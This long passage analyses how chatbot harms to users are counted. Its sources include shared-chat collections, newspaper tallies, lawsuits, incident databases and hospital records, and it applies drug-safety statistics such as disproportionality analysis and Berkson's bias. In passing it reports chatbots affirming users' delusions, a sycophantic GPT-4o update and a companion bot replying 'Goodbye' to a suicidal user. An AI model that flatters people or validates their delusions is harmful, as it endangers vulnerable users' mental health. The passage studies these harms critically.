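Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) built the broadest such collection, *ShareChat*. They retrieved 142,808 conversations with ChatGPT, Perplexity, Grok, Gemini and Claude by searching the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, for addresses in the format each service uses for shared chats. More than 70% of the conversations came from ChatGPT and fewer than 1,000 from Claude. Requests for information were the most common type, at about 40%, and technical help was the next largest named category, at 12%.

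Researchers can't calculate a rate per user from these collections for most services, because most shared links don't identify the user. Fifty ChatGPT chats involving delusions could come from fifty people or from five. Yan and colleagues could count users only for Perplexity, where 4,763 people had shared 17,305 chats, an average of about 3.6 each.

### What newspapers found in shared chats

In August 2025, the *Wall Street Journal* analysed 96,000 ChatGPT transcripts that users had shared online since May 2023. Its reporters reviewed more than 100 unusually long ones and found dozens with delusional characteristics, according to a summary on Slashdot. In one exchange of nearly five hours, ChatGPT helped a user invent a theory of physics called "The Orion Equation". In another, it wrote that it was in contact with aliens.

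The analysis gives no usable rate. If "dozens" means 50, about 50% of the 100 or so chats that the reporters reviewed were delusional, but they picked those chats for their length, and delusional exchanges are likely to run longer than routine requests. Dividing 50 by all 96,000 chats gives 0.05%, which leaves out any delusional chats among those they didn't review. That is close to OpenAI's figure of 0.07% of weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania, but OpenAI's figure is a share of people, not chats. Even an exact count would need correcting for selection. With a selection ratio of 10, a pool share of 0.05% implies a true rate of 0.005%, and with a ratio of 0.2 it implies about 0.26%.

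Other outlets treated the sample as more representative than it was. In *Leaked Logs Show ChatGPT Coaxing Users Into Psychosis About Antichrist, Aliens*, Landymore admitted that it was hard to say how common the problem was, but called the transcripts a "random assortment". The sample wasn't random, because it excluded chats that nobody had shared. The Asia Business Daily's *After a 5-Hour Chat with ChatGPT* described "frequent cases" of users coming to believe ChatGPT's delusional claims, but the analysis couldn't show that such cases were frequent.

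The *Journal* made two broader claims in its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. The first is that similarities among the cases show they "aren't isolated incidents", and dozens of similar transcripts support that. The second is that the longer people talked to a chatbot, the more likely it was to steer them into delusion. A review of unusually long chats cannot establish this, because it has no short ones for comparison. The reporters also interviewed people who had become deluded, but those interviews don't provide the missing comparison. If long chats do contain more delusions, one reason could be that deluded people keep talking.

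The *Washington Post* later analysed about 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, also from shared links that the Internet Archive had preserved. An article by the lawyer Stephen Embry, excerpted in beSpacific's *Washington Post Analysis Shows We Are Talking Too Much*, presents one of the findings as a fact about users in general, saying that "most people" use ChatGPT to get specific information. That may well be true, since OpenAI's own figures put information-seeking among the three main uses, but shared chats can't show what people ask in the chats they don't share.

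Embry's conclusion about privacy is more doubtful. Writing for the legal news site Above the Law, Embry infers from the *Post*'s analysis that people don't recognise the danger of confiding in a chatbot and seem to think their chats are private. But everyone in the sample had made a shareable link to a conversation, which users who worry about privacy would tend to avoid. The sample therefore probably overstates how careless the average user is.

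These analyses are also less independent than they seem. The *Journal*'s transcripts and ShareChat's ChatGPT conversations both run from May 2023 to August 2025, and both ShareChat and the *Post* relied on the Internet Archive. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* reports that a researcher had collected a similar number of shared chats from Google's index. Many conversations probably appear in several of these collections. OpenAI has since removed the option that let search engines find shared chats, so chats collected this way largely show ChatGPT as it was before the autumn of 2025.

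The collections are also tiny compared with ChatGPT's traffic. Users were sending about 29,000 messages a second in mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. At about five messages each, the *Journal*'s 96,000 transcripts amount to less than 20 seconds of use. A random sample of that size would still be more than large enough.

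### Chats that people keep to themselves

Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their collection, ShareChat, is self-selected. They expect people to share conversations they consider appropriate or valuable, and see the low rate of toxic messages as a sign of this. OpenAI's moderation software flagged 2.9% of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6.05% in WildChat, a collection of chats from people who agreed to have them recorded.

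That comparison is weak evidence about sharing, because WildChat isn't typical either. It offered free, anonymous access to ChatGPT, which may have attracted people with something to hide. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which analysed both collections, warns that differences between them also reflect geography and model versions. Toxicity is also a poor measure of harm. The software looks for content such as harassment, violence and sexual material, so it probably wouldn't flag a friendly reply agreeing that the user is a prophet.

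Personal details give a better indication of what people leave out of the chats they share. In *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 100,342 shared chats from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot for personal details, and found some in 8.1%. They call this a lower bound for chatbot conversations in general, because people considered these chats suitable for sharing. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) found personal data in 35% of the conversations in the ChatGPT histories of 300 paid volunteers.

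If the two studies had measured the same thing in comparable users, the formula for odds would give a selection ratio of about 0.16, meaning a chat with personal details would be a sixth as likely to become public as one without. The real ratio is probably closer to 1, because Karnam and colleagues used a broader definition, which included personal views and feelings, and recruited only people with at least 100 conversations. These differences would produce some of the gap between the studies even if people shared chats at random.

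Embarrassment can keep users from sharing a chat. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026) coded comments by Character.AI users, and one theme was not wanting anyone to know that they use it. Some users also change their minds after sharing. Mollaeefar and colleagues found 102,683 links to ChatGPT conversations but could retrieve only 88,733. Some of the failures were technical, but others came from changes in the platform's policy or in users' privacy settings. If people are quicker to withdraw chats they regret, a collection made months later will contain fewer of the worst ones.

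Accidental sharing biases the collections in the opposite direction by adding chats that their owners would never have posted. Some people exposed intimate conversations without realising that a search engine could find them.

The direction of the bias therefore depends on the type of harm. People who believe they have made a great discovery or received a revelation have a strong reason to publish the conversation, and the delusions the *Journal* found were of this kind. People who depend on a chatbot for company, or have asked one about suicide, have good reason to keep the conversation private. A collection of shared links could easily overstate the first kind of harm and understate the second, and no single correction would fix both errors.

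### Screenshots of companion chatbots

Two studies of screenshots from the discussion site Reddit report much higher rates of harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, analysed 35,390 posts and conversation excerpts from a forum for users of Replika, an app whose chatbot acts as a friend or romantic partner. They classed 29.3% as containing harmful behaviour by the chatbot. Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, extracted dialogues from more than 30,000 screenshots in several companion forums, including Replika's. In 26.78% of them, moderation software gave at least one message a high score for harassment, violence, sexual content or self-harm.

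The two percentages are close, but they measure different things. Zhang and colleagues counted only what the chatbot did, while Chu and colleagues also counted what the user wrote. Much of the flagged text in the second study came from users abusing a chatbot. Within the first four turns, users' messages first crossed the threshold for harassment in 1,947 cases and for self-harm in 164. Both studies also include role-play. For example, Zhang and colleagues count Replika pretending to pass a user a cannabis cigarette as facilitating substance use. Both percentages are rates of assistant failure or offensive text among posts that people found worth sharing, and Chu and colleagues say their sample over-represents extreme exchanges.

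Some of the failures are still serious. In one screenshot, a user says they will try to end their life that night, and the chatbot answers "Goodbye".

The audience may also encourage people to produce alarming chats. Chu and colleagues found that humour and entertainment was the largest theme in the comments under posts with harmful chatbot replies. A forum that rewards such posts gives its members a reason to provoke the chatbot into saying something outrageous. The selection formula assumes that the harmful cases already exist when people choose which to show, so it can't correct for cases that people created only to post them.

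### What a screenshot leaves out

The dialogues in Chu and colleagues' screenshots have a median of five turns, so a reader can't see whether the user had asked the chatbot to play a villain ten turns earlier. A shared link usually solves this by showing the conversation from the start.

But even a link can leave out what the chatbot knew before the conversation began. Users can write custom instructions that apply to every chat, and some services store a memory of earlier ones. The ShareChat records contain neither, so a reply that follows a hidden instruction can look unprompted. The missing context can also hide harm, because one odd exchange may be the only public trace of a delusion that developed over months. Landymore quotes Etienne Brisson, founder of the Human Line Project, who singled out ChatGPT's memory as especially damaging because users feel heard when it recalls details from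 past conversations.

The model version is often missing too. Yan and colleagues could recover it for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, but not for Claude or Perplexity. Without a version, nobody can tell whether a failure came from a model still in use.

Anyone can easily fake a screenshot by changing the text of a web page in their browser before capturing it. A working link to a shared conversation is harder to forge because the page comes from the company's server. Chu and colleagues had three people check 200 screenshots and found that the text extraction was about 90% accurate. That check tested whether software read the images correctly, so it would not detect a doctored image.

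A genuine, complete conversation can still mislead readers if it took many attempts to get. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to some question 2% of the time. A user who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one such answer, and can post only that one. Readers can also end up seeing only the dangerous answer without anyone intending to deceive them, if 50 people each ask once and only a person who got that answer posts it. In both cases, readers who assume the chatbot always answers this way will overestimate the frequency fiftyfold.

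Repeating the question gives a better estimate if the tester has the same model, instructions and earlier messages, but it takes many attempts. If 100 attempts produce no bad answer, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts. A few failed attempts to reproduce a screenshot are therefore weak evidence that it is fake. ChatGPT users were sending 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, so a failure that occurred once in a million messages would have happened 2,500 times a day.

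## Press cases, lawsuits and incident reports

Newspapers, lawyers and the editors of incident databases keep running counts of people who came to harm after using a chatbot. These cases often come with more evidence than a screenshot, because somebody has interviewed the family or read the whole conversation. But a case enters the count only when a reporter, lawyer or editor takes it up.

### Cases found by newspapers

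By November 2025, reporters at the *New York Times* had found almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Three of them died and nine went to hospital, according to the passage quoted in Information for Practice's *‘ChatGPT Psychosis’* (2025). Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* cites OpenAI's chief executive as saying that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, which gives about 1 reported case per 16 million users. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people in a single week, more than 11,000 times the newspaper's count.

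The *Times* could count only the crises its reporters found, and OpenAI's figure includes people who would have been ill anyway, so neither number is an estimate of how many people ChatGPT harmed.

Selection also affects the mix of cases. Three of the 50 cases (6%) involved a death, whereas four of the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project (2%) described a suicide. With so few deaths, the difference could be chance, but a death also leaves records that reporters can check, and editors are more likely to print stories about it.

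A later *Times* tally counts clinicians instead. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists described their experiences of patients' chatbot use, most of them bad. One clinician may have seen several affected patients, and clinicians who had seen none had little reason to reply.

### Lawsuits

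The number of lawsuits depends on lawyers' decisions as well as on harm. The *Tort case tracker* on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World went from 6 product-liability cases against AI companies to 13 after seven plaintiffs sued OpenAI on November 6, 2025. One firm, the Social Media Victims Law Center, apparently filed all seven, according to the blog's *OpenAI hit with 7 new tort lawsuits, 4 involving suicides* (2025), so the timing of the increase depended on when that firm was ready to file.

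Later counts use different rules. The psychiatrists Frances and Pierre (2026) knew of at least 10 suits against OpenAI and Character.AI by the end of 2025. The suits involved six adults and four minors, and seven of these ten people had died by suicide. The most recent figure comes from The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

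| Date | Suits | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|
| Before November 6, 2025 | 6 | Product-liability suits against OpenAI, or against Character.AI and Google |
| November 7, 2025 | 13 | The same, after seven filings in one day |
| End of 2025 | At least 10 | Suits against OpenAI and Character.AI known to Frances and Pierre |
| December 1, 2026 | 33 | Coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco |

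The table cannot show a trend, since the last row covers only one court and leaves out Character.AI. The number of suits also doesn't equal the number of harmful conversations. Seven of the suits filed in April 2026 concern a single school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to the plaintiffs' law firm Edelson (2026). The harms vary as well. In Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, the plaintiff says that bad medical advice led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Broader totals are even less useful for estimating harm to users. Information is Beautiful's *Who’s Suing Whom in AI?* (2026) counts over 100 suits against AI companies by June 2026, but most are about copyright.

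State governments have also filed suits that don't correspond to individual victims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 complaints from two days in October 2026. Eight came from state attorneys general who shared the same counsel and used large identical passages, one was a proposed class action over children's data, and only four were individual injury claims. California's attorney general sued in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026).

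A case reaches court only if an injured user or a relative blames the chatbot, finds a lawyer, and has losses large enough to justify the expense. This can take months. Mathias Habib, a Lebanese 15-year-old, died by suicide in April 2026. The San Francisco Focal reports that his family spent three months without information from investigators, then found American lawyers, who sued in October. A count by filing date would place the case six months after his death. Habib's father is the first plaintiff from the Middle East in the coordinated group, so these suits probably miss most harm outside North America.

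The number of lawsuits depends partly on the law. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service and not a product, which would protect it from the strict standards of product liability. If the courts agree, lawyers will probably bring fewer cases, regardless of how many users are harmed. Advertising by law firms has the opposite effect. For example, Edelson's page on its chatbot cases includes advice on who may have a claim.

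Complaints can still be valuable evidence because they often quote long, dated stretches of conversation. They are also one side's allegations, which a court would test at trial. A trial could also reveal a company's internal figures, including the missing denominator. But the first group of Character.AI cases ended in January 2026 in confidential settlements with no admission of wrongdoing, according to *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026).

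### Incident databases

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it qualifies and whether it describes a new incident or one already listed. The OECD runs a similar monitor that uses software to find incidents in news articles. Both depend mainly on published reports, so cases that journalists haven't covered rarely appear.

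A search of the AI Incident Database by Mengesha and colleagues found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts linked to chatbots in 2025. The lawsuits filed on a single day that November described four suicides, which suggests how incomplete such a search can be. Adding up counts from different sources would not fix this, because the same death can appear in a newspaper, a complaint and a database entry.

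### What drug regulators know about such reports

Drug regulators have decades of experience with counts like these. In the United States, patients, relatives and doctors can report suspected side effects to FAERS, a database run by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Reporting is voluntary for them, but a manufacturer must forward any report it receives, as *Population scale data reveals the antidepressant effects of ketamine and other therapeutics* explains. The database has no reliable count of the people who took each drug, so it cannot show what share of them had a side effect.

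Most side effects are never reported to such a database. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of reactions went unreported, with the middle half of the studies between 82% and 98%. Each report therefore represents about 17 reactions at the median, and between about 6 and 50 across the middle half of the studies. In 19 studies of specific serious reactions, the median unreported share was still 85%.

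Multiplying the *Times*'s 50 cases by 17 to get 850 would have no basis, because a doctor deciding whether to fill in a form and a reporter searching for cases miss different things. The calculation also assumes that the suspected cause was the real one in every reported case. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* describes 81 patients with bone death in the jaw whose condition was blamed solely on one class of drugs, although they had also received chemotherapy, steroids or both. Someone reporting harm to a chatbot user who was also sleepless, isolated and taking drugs could make the same mistake. A count of reports can therefore miss most cases of harm and still include some that the chatbot did not cause.

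Publicity changes how many people report. After French doctors heard warnings in 2001 about rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, reports of it more than doubled. Researchers call this stimulated reporting, or notoriety bias. *Review of Statistical Methodologies for Detecting Drug–Drug Interactions Using Spontaneous Reporting Systems* also describes a ripple effect, in which reports rise for other drugs of the same class. News about ChatGPT could prompt reports about Gemini in the same way. Publicity probably doesn't affect reports of all harms equally. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events*, a study of antidepressants in young people, lists suicidality among the events that people may report more readily.

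The number of reports may also depend on how long a product has been on the market. The Weber effect is a claimed pattern in which reports rise for about two years after a drug's launch and then fall. The pattern does not always hold. *Diverging Safety Signals* looked for it in three drugs for spinal muscular atrophy and found it in only one. Applying it to chatbots would be harder still, because the model behind ChatGPT has changed many times since the product launched in November 2022, and it is unclear which launch to count from.

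### Disproportionality analysis

Disproportionality analysis lets a regulator check, without a denominator, whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The steps below follow *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024), with invented numbers for AI assistants.

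Suppose a regulator holds 1,000 reports of harm, of which 200 concern Assistant A. The analyst first sorts them into a two-by-two table.

| | Delusions | Other harms |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | a = 10 | b = 190 |
| All other assistants | c = 40 | d = 760 |

The next step is the reporting odds ratio (ROR), which compares the odds that a report about Assistant A concerns delusions with the same odds for the other assistants:

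ROR = (a/b) / (c/d) = ad / bc = (10 × 760) / (190 × 40) = 1

Delusions are as common among reports about Assistant A as among reports about its competitors. To allow for chance, the analyst calculates a 95% confidence interval by dividing and multiplying the ROR by e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)). Here the interval runs from 0.49 to 2.04. Analysts commonly count a result as a signal when the lower end of the interval is above 1 and there are at least three reports, so this table shows no signal.

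Now suppose a newspaper runs a series on people who became deluded while using Assistant A. The risk to users stays the same, but affected users become three times as likely to report, so *a* rises from 10 to 30. The ROR is now 3, with an interval from 1.8 to 4.9, which gives Assistant A a clear signal due entirely to the newspaper series.

Only publicity about the pairing does this. A scandal about Assistant A that doubled reports of every harm would double both a and b, and a general scare about chatbot delusions would double both a and c. In either case the ROR would stay at 1. The ripple effect can remove a signal. If the series also doubled reports of delusions about the other assistants, from 40 to 80, the ROR would fall from 3 to 1.5 and the interval would include 1.

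The same cancellation can hide real danger. If Assistant A doubled its users' risk of every harm in the database, a and b would both double and the ROR would not change. The ROR would also be the same whether Assistant A had a million users or a billion. Disproportionality analysis can therefore detect signals but not estimate incidence. Cutroneo and colleagues treat it as a first screen, after which someone with clinical training reads the individual reports. They criticise published studies that present the results as risks.

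The chatbot reports collected so far allow little analysis. Of the 185 accounts that Morrin and colleagues analysed, 126 involved ChatGPT, 15 Character.AI and 7 Claude. The seven Claude reports are too few to divide by type of harm, and ChatGPT's 68% share may only reflect its share of the market.

### Why reported onsets cluster in mid-2025

Most of the dated onsets in those accounts fall in the second and third quarters of 2025. The most discussed explanation is the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, but it fits only the start of the cluster because OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Some users were also in trouble before the update. In March, OpenAI executives were receiving emails about strange, revelatory conversations, according to the *Times* article reproduced in MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

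Longer-lasting changes to the product are more plausible causes. Morrin and colleagues point out that ChatGPT began to remember earlier conversations more fully in April, and that feature stayed. GPT-4o itself remained the default model until GPT-5 replaced it in August, which would fit a decline late in the year.

Growth in use must account for some of the rise, but it can't explain the fall, because ChatGPT went from 800 million weekly users in October 2025 to 900 million by the following February while reported onsets declined. Comparing reports with use can rule out growth as the whole explanation for a rise. For example, serious drug reactions reported to the FDA between 1998 and 2005 increased four times faster than outpatient prescriptions, according to *Why are there deadly drugs?*. That comparison doesn't show whether the drugs had become more dangerous or doctors had become more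 willing to report reactions.

Press attention and the dates of collection could produce much of the cluster without any change in risk. Coverage grew through 2025, and the Human Line Project's form opened in August. People who had recently been ill would have found the form while the events were fresh in their minds. Someone who recovered from an episode in early 2024 had probably stopped thinking about it, or had never connected it with a chatbot. The 86 dated reports aren't enough to distinguish these effects from a change in risk, but other data could be.

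| Explanation | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The April update | A jump in delusional replies in random samples of ChatGPT traffic from the days when the update was live, and no jump on other services |
| Memory of earlier chats | More new cases among users who had the feature than among similar users who didn't, continuing after April |
| Growth in use | A steady number of new cases per million users |
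| Press attention | More reports after major stories, including reports of old episodes, with no change in random samples of traffic |

OpenAI has most of what this would require. The support group could help with the last row by publishing the date of each submission alongside the date of onset and asking people how they heard about the form.

### Duties to report

Drug companies must forward emailed complaints of harm to the FDA. OpenAI had no comparable duty in the United States when its executives received such emails in March 2025.

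Laws have since filled parts of this gap. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to report each year, from July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That number depends on how much distress the software detects, so a company that improves its detection will appear to have more users in crisis. California's SB 53, signed two weeks earlier, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents, but its definitions focus on catastrophes, and one user's suicide after months of conversation would not normally qualify. The European Union's AI Act comes closer to covering such cases, because it requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, including deaths or serious harm to health that the system directly or indirectly led to. However, the company first judges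 whether the system led to the harm, whereas drug reporting requires only a suspicion.

ChatGPT Is Eating the World records a letter in which 42 state attorneys general asked 13 AI companies, among other safeguards, to handle mental health incidents as they handle security breaches, with published reporting procedures and notice to affected users. Morrin and colleagues call for prospective surveillance, which would follow users over time instead of waiting for them to come forward.

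Voluntary disclosure is a poor substitute for mandatory reporting because companies choose what to release. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Raicu, has called for more voluntary disclosure but warned that companies tend to publish material that reflects well on them. Mandatory reporting would remove that choice, but it would yield a rate only if companies also had to state how many people used each model version in the same period. Even then, it would be a rate of reports, and harms are usually under-reported.

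### Acting before the rate is known

Drug regulators can act before they know how often a harm occurs. Cutroneo and colleagues use "signal" to mean information that is likely enough to be true to justify checking it and, when necessary, taking remedial action. The argument for applying this standard to chatbots is that some remedies cost little and the harm can be fatal.

In early 2025, after a study with MIT found troubling results among heavy users, OpenAI safety researchers considered prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and the company did not pursue the idea until reports of severe cases arrived months later. Their objection may have been fair, but reminding people to take a break requires much less evidence than claiming to know how often ChatGPT causes psychosis.

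Reports can also push companies towards the wrong remedy, since publicity favours dramatic harms over common ones. The unknown harm rate matters more for some remedies than for others. If the rate among 800 million users is between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 10,000, then between 80 and 80,000 people are harmed. A break reminder is probably worth having even if the number is 80. Ending companion-style conversations would deprive many users of comfort, so that decision depends heavily on whether the number is 80 or 80,000.

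## Psychiatric cases and hospital records

Psychiatrists can supply a clinical diagnosis and a medical history from before the patient used the chatbot, which newspapers and support groups usually can't. Hospitals also know how many patients they treated, so their records include a denominator. But a harmed user appears in this evidence only if they see a clinician who learns about the chatbot and writes it down.

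### One case report and a count of 12

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes an early detailed case from UCSF, of a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania. She began using GPT-4o when she was short of sleep after a long spell on call. During another sleepless night, she asked it to help her find a digital version of her brother, who had died three years earlier. It told her that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and that she wasn't crazy. Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. The delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

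Her doctors read the chat log, so what the chatbot wrote is not in doubt, but it is harder to say how much it contributed to her delusions. She had a history of depression and anxiety, took a stimulant for ADHD and had barely slept. When a suspected drug reaction disappears and then returns after the patient takes the drug again, doctors treat the return as fairly strong evidence that the drug was the cause. Similarly, her delusions came back three months later, after she had resumed using ChatGPT. But by then she had also stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep while travelling. The delusions returned even though she was now using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

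Other case reports have the same difficulty. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient in London whose chatbot use was one of several interacting factors rather than the primary cause.

Keith Sakata, another UCSF psychiatrist, said in August 2025 that he had seen 12 people that year who were hospitalized after losing touch with reality because of AI. The figure spread widely, but without the number of other patients he had seen. John Torous, who directs digital psychiatry at a Boston hospital, expected a surge of such patients after reading the news but did not see one, according to Harvard's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026).

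Both accounts can be accurate. San Francisco probably has more heavy users of chatbots than most cities, and a doctor known for an interest in a problem sees more of it. People outside the hospital also bring Sakata cases. *KI-assoziierte Psychose* (Augustin, 2025), an early German overview, cites Sakata's reading of the chat transcripts of a 56-year-old Connecticut man whose story had appeared in the *Wall Street Journal*.

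### The referral filter

Suppose a region has 1,000 patients with psychosis, of whom 10% are heavy chatbot users. Doctors refer 30% of the heavy users to a specialist who is interested in AI, but only 3% of the other patients. The specialist sees 30 of the 100 heavy users and 27 of the other 900 patients. Heavy users make up 30 of these 57 patients, or about 53%, compared with 10% of all patients with psychosis in the region.

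The doctors in this example made sensible referrals, and the specialist counted correctly. The selection ratio is only 10, but later filters multiply it. If the specialist publishes half of the heavy users' cases and 1% of the others, the ratio becomes 500, and heavy users account for 98% of the published cases.

Publicity can create a false trend here too. If the specialist appears on television and doctors refer twice as many heavy users the next year, it will seem to the clinic's staff that the problem has doubled.

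Selection by referral affects emergency departments less, because many patients arrive without one, and this is a reason to take Torous's observation seriously. However, emergency staff have little time, and if they don't ask about chatbots, a patient who used one looks the same to them as a patient who didn't.

### Berkson's bias

Selective referral changes how common chatbot use appears among people with psychosis. Chatbot use and psychosis can also both affect who becomes a patient, which changes how strongly they appear to be linked. The statistician Joseph Berkson described this second effect, now called Berkson's bias, in 1946.

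Chatbot use and being in care are correlated, probably because distress leads people to both. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, surveyed 1,009 people aged 12 to 21. Among those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health, 27.7% had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 19.2% of the whole sample.

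In a hypothetical population of 100,000 people, 10% are heavy chatbot users and 1% have delusions, with no connection between the two. The chance of entering psychiatric care is 1% for people with neither, 5% for heavy users without delusions, 20% for people with delusions who are not heavy users, and 25% for people with both. Psychiatric services then treat 520 heavy users, of whom 25 (4.8%) have delusions, and 1,071 other people, of whom 180 (16.8%) have delusions. The rate of delusions in the population is 1% for both groups, but among patients heavy chatbot use seems to protect against delusions.

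The comparison patients, who don't have delusions, must be in care for some other reason. One such reason is heavy chatbot use, or the sleeplessness and distress that accompany it, so heavy users are over-represented in the comparison group.

The size of the distortion depends only on the four chances of entering care:

odds ratio among patients = odds ratio in the population × (chance with both × chance with neither) / (chance with heavy use only × chance with delusions only)

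In the example, the multiplier is (25 × 1) / (5 × 20) = 0.25. Records from the same clinics can therefore show a link where none exists, reverse a real one or hide it, depending on the true association.

| Odds ratio in the population | Odds ratio among patients | What a study of patients would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no link) | 0.25 | A protective link appears |
| 2 (heavy users at higher risk) | 0.5 | The link reverses |
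| 4 (heavy users at much higher risk) | 1 | The link vanishes |

The bias can also exaggerate danger. Suppose 1% of people with neither heavy use nor delusions enter treatment, and the same share of people with heavy use alone. Suppose also that 20% of people with delusions alone enter treatment, but 60% of people with both do, because their families find delusional chat logs and take alarm. The multiplier is then 3, and heavy use and delusions look strongly linked even if they are unrelated. The bias disappears only when the multiplier is exactly 1.

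A study of every patient in a hospital avoids the selection caused by referral to a specialist, but it is still subject to Berkson's bias because it excludes people who never became patients.

### Two searches of hospital records

Two research teams have searched the records of large mental health services for mentions of chatbots. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* (Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, 2025) covers the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, and *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covers Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee.

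| | Central Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Patients | 53,974 | 215,712 |
| Records | 10,712,856 notes | 578,058 records |
| Matches | 181 notes on 126 patients contained a search term | 187 encounters with 73 patients remained after screening |
| Patients with possible harm | 38 | 28 |
| Share of all patients | 0.070% | 0.013% |

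The Danish team searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT", and ten variant spellings of each that ChatGPT had suggested. Two researchers read the 181 notes and looked for any sign that a chatbot might have contributed to a patient's symptoms. Among the 38 patients with such signs, delusions were most common (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (6) and eating disorders (5). The notes also described 32 patients using chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for company or to understand their illness, and 20 using them for practical tasks.

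*Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, a preprint by Bergson and colleagues, looked only at psychosis. The researchers searched for AI-related words, such as "ChatGPT" and "AI", and kept patients diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Two raters sorted the 73 remaining patients and judged that chatbot use had worsened psychosis in 28. Another 17 had used AI neutrally, for instance to look up recipes, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Some of that last group may well have used chatbots without anyone writing it down, which would make 28 cases of harm an undercount.

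The two studies' rates for delusions alone are closer than they appear in the table. The 11 Danish patients are 0.020% of the total, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. This agreement only weakly supports either figure, since both depend on what clinicians chose to record.

Selection also affected which hospital did the research. Vanderbilt's clinicians searched their records after seeing a rise in patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). A hospital whose staff had noticed no such rise would have had less reason to look. The first published rates may therefore come from hospitals with unusually many cases or unusually alert staff.

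### What 0.013% measures

The 0.013% that Bergson and colleagues report is a share of everyone who received mental health care, although they describe it as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. The diagnosis restricts only the numerator. The denominator includes people treated for anxiety or depression who had no psychosis for a chatbot to worsen, people who never used a chatbot, and people last seen in early 2023, when few patients had tried one.

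The table shows how much these choices matter. The 5%, the 30% and the one in ten are assumptions for illustration.

| Denominator | Patients | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mental health patients | 215,712 | 28 | 0.013% |
| Patients with a psychotic disorder, if they are 5% | 10,786 | 28 | 0.26% |
| Those who also use chatbots, if they are 30% | 3,236 | 28 | 0.87% |
| The same, if the notes reveal one case in ten | 3,236 | 280 | 8.7% |

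The last figure is more than 600 times the first, and the published data do not rule out either.

Bergson and colleagues also write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages. The numbers are similar, but OpenAI counted possible signs of psychosis or mania whatever the cause, while Bergson and colleagues counted patients, over more than three years, whose psychosis a chatbot seems to have worsened. The Danish figure of 0.070% is even closer to OpenAI's user figure, also by coincidence.

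#### What the notes leave out

The best clue to how much the notes miss is a survey at a psychotherapy clinic in Essen, Germany. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked consecutive new patients whether they had consulted an AI chatbot about their mental health, and 245 of the 812 who answered (30.1%) said they had. The Danish notes mention a chatbot for 126 of 53,974 patients (0.23%), and that includes use for practical tasks.

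Some of this 130-fold gap is real. The German patients answered between October 2025 and March 2026, when chatbots were more popular, and they had different illnesses. But the Danish notes evidently omit most chatbot use.

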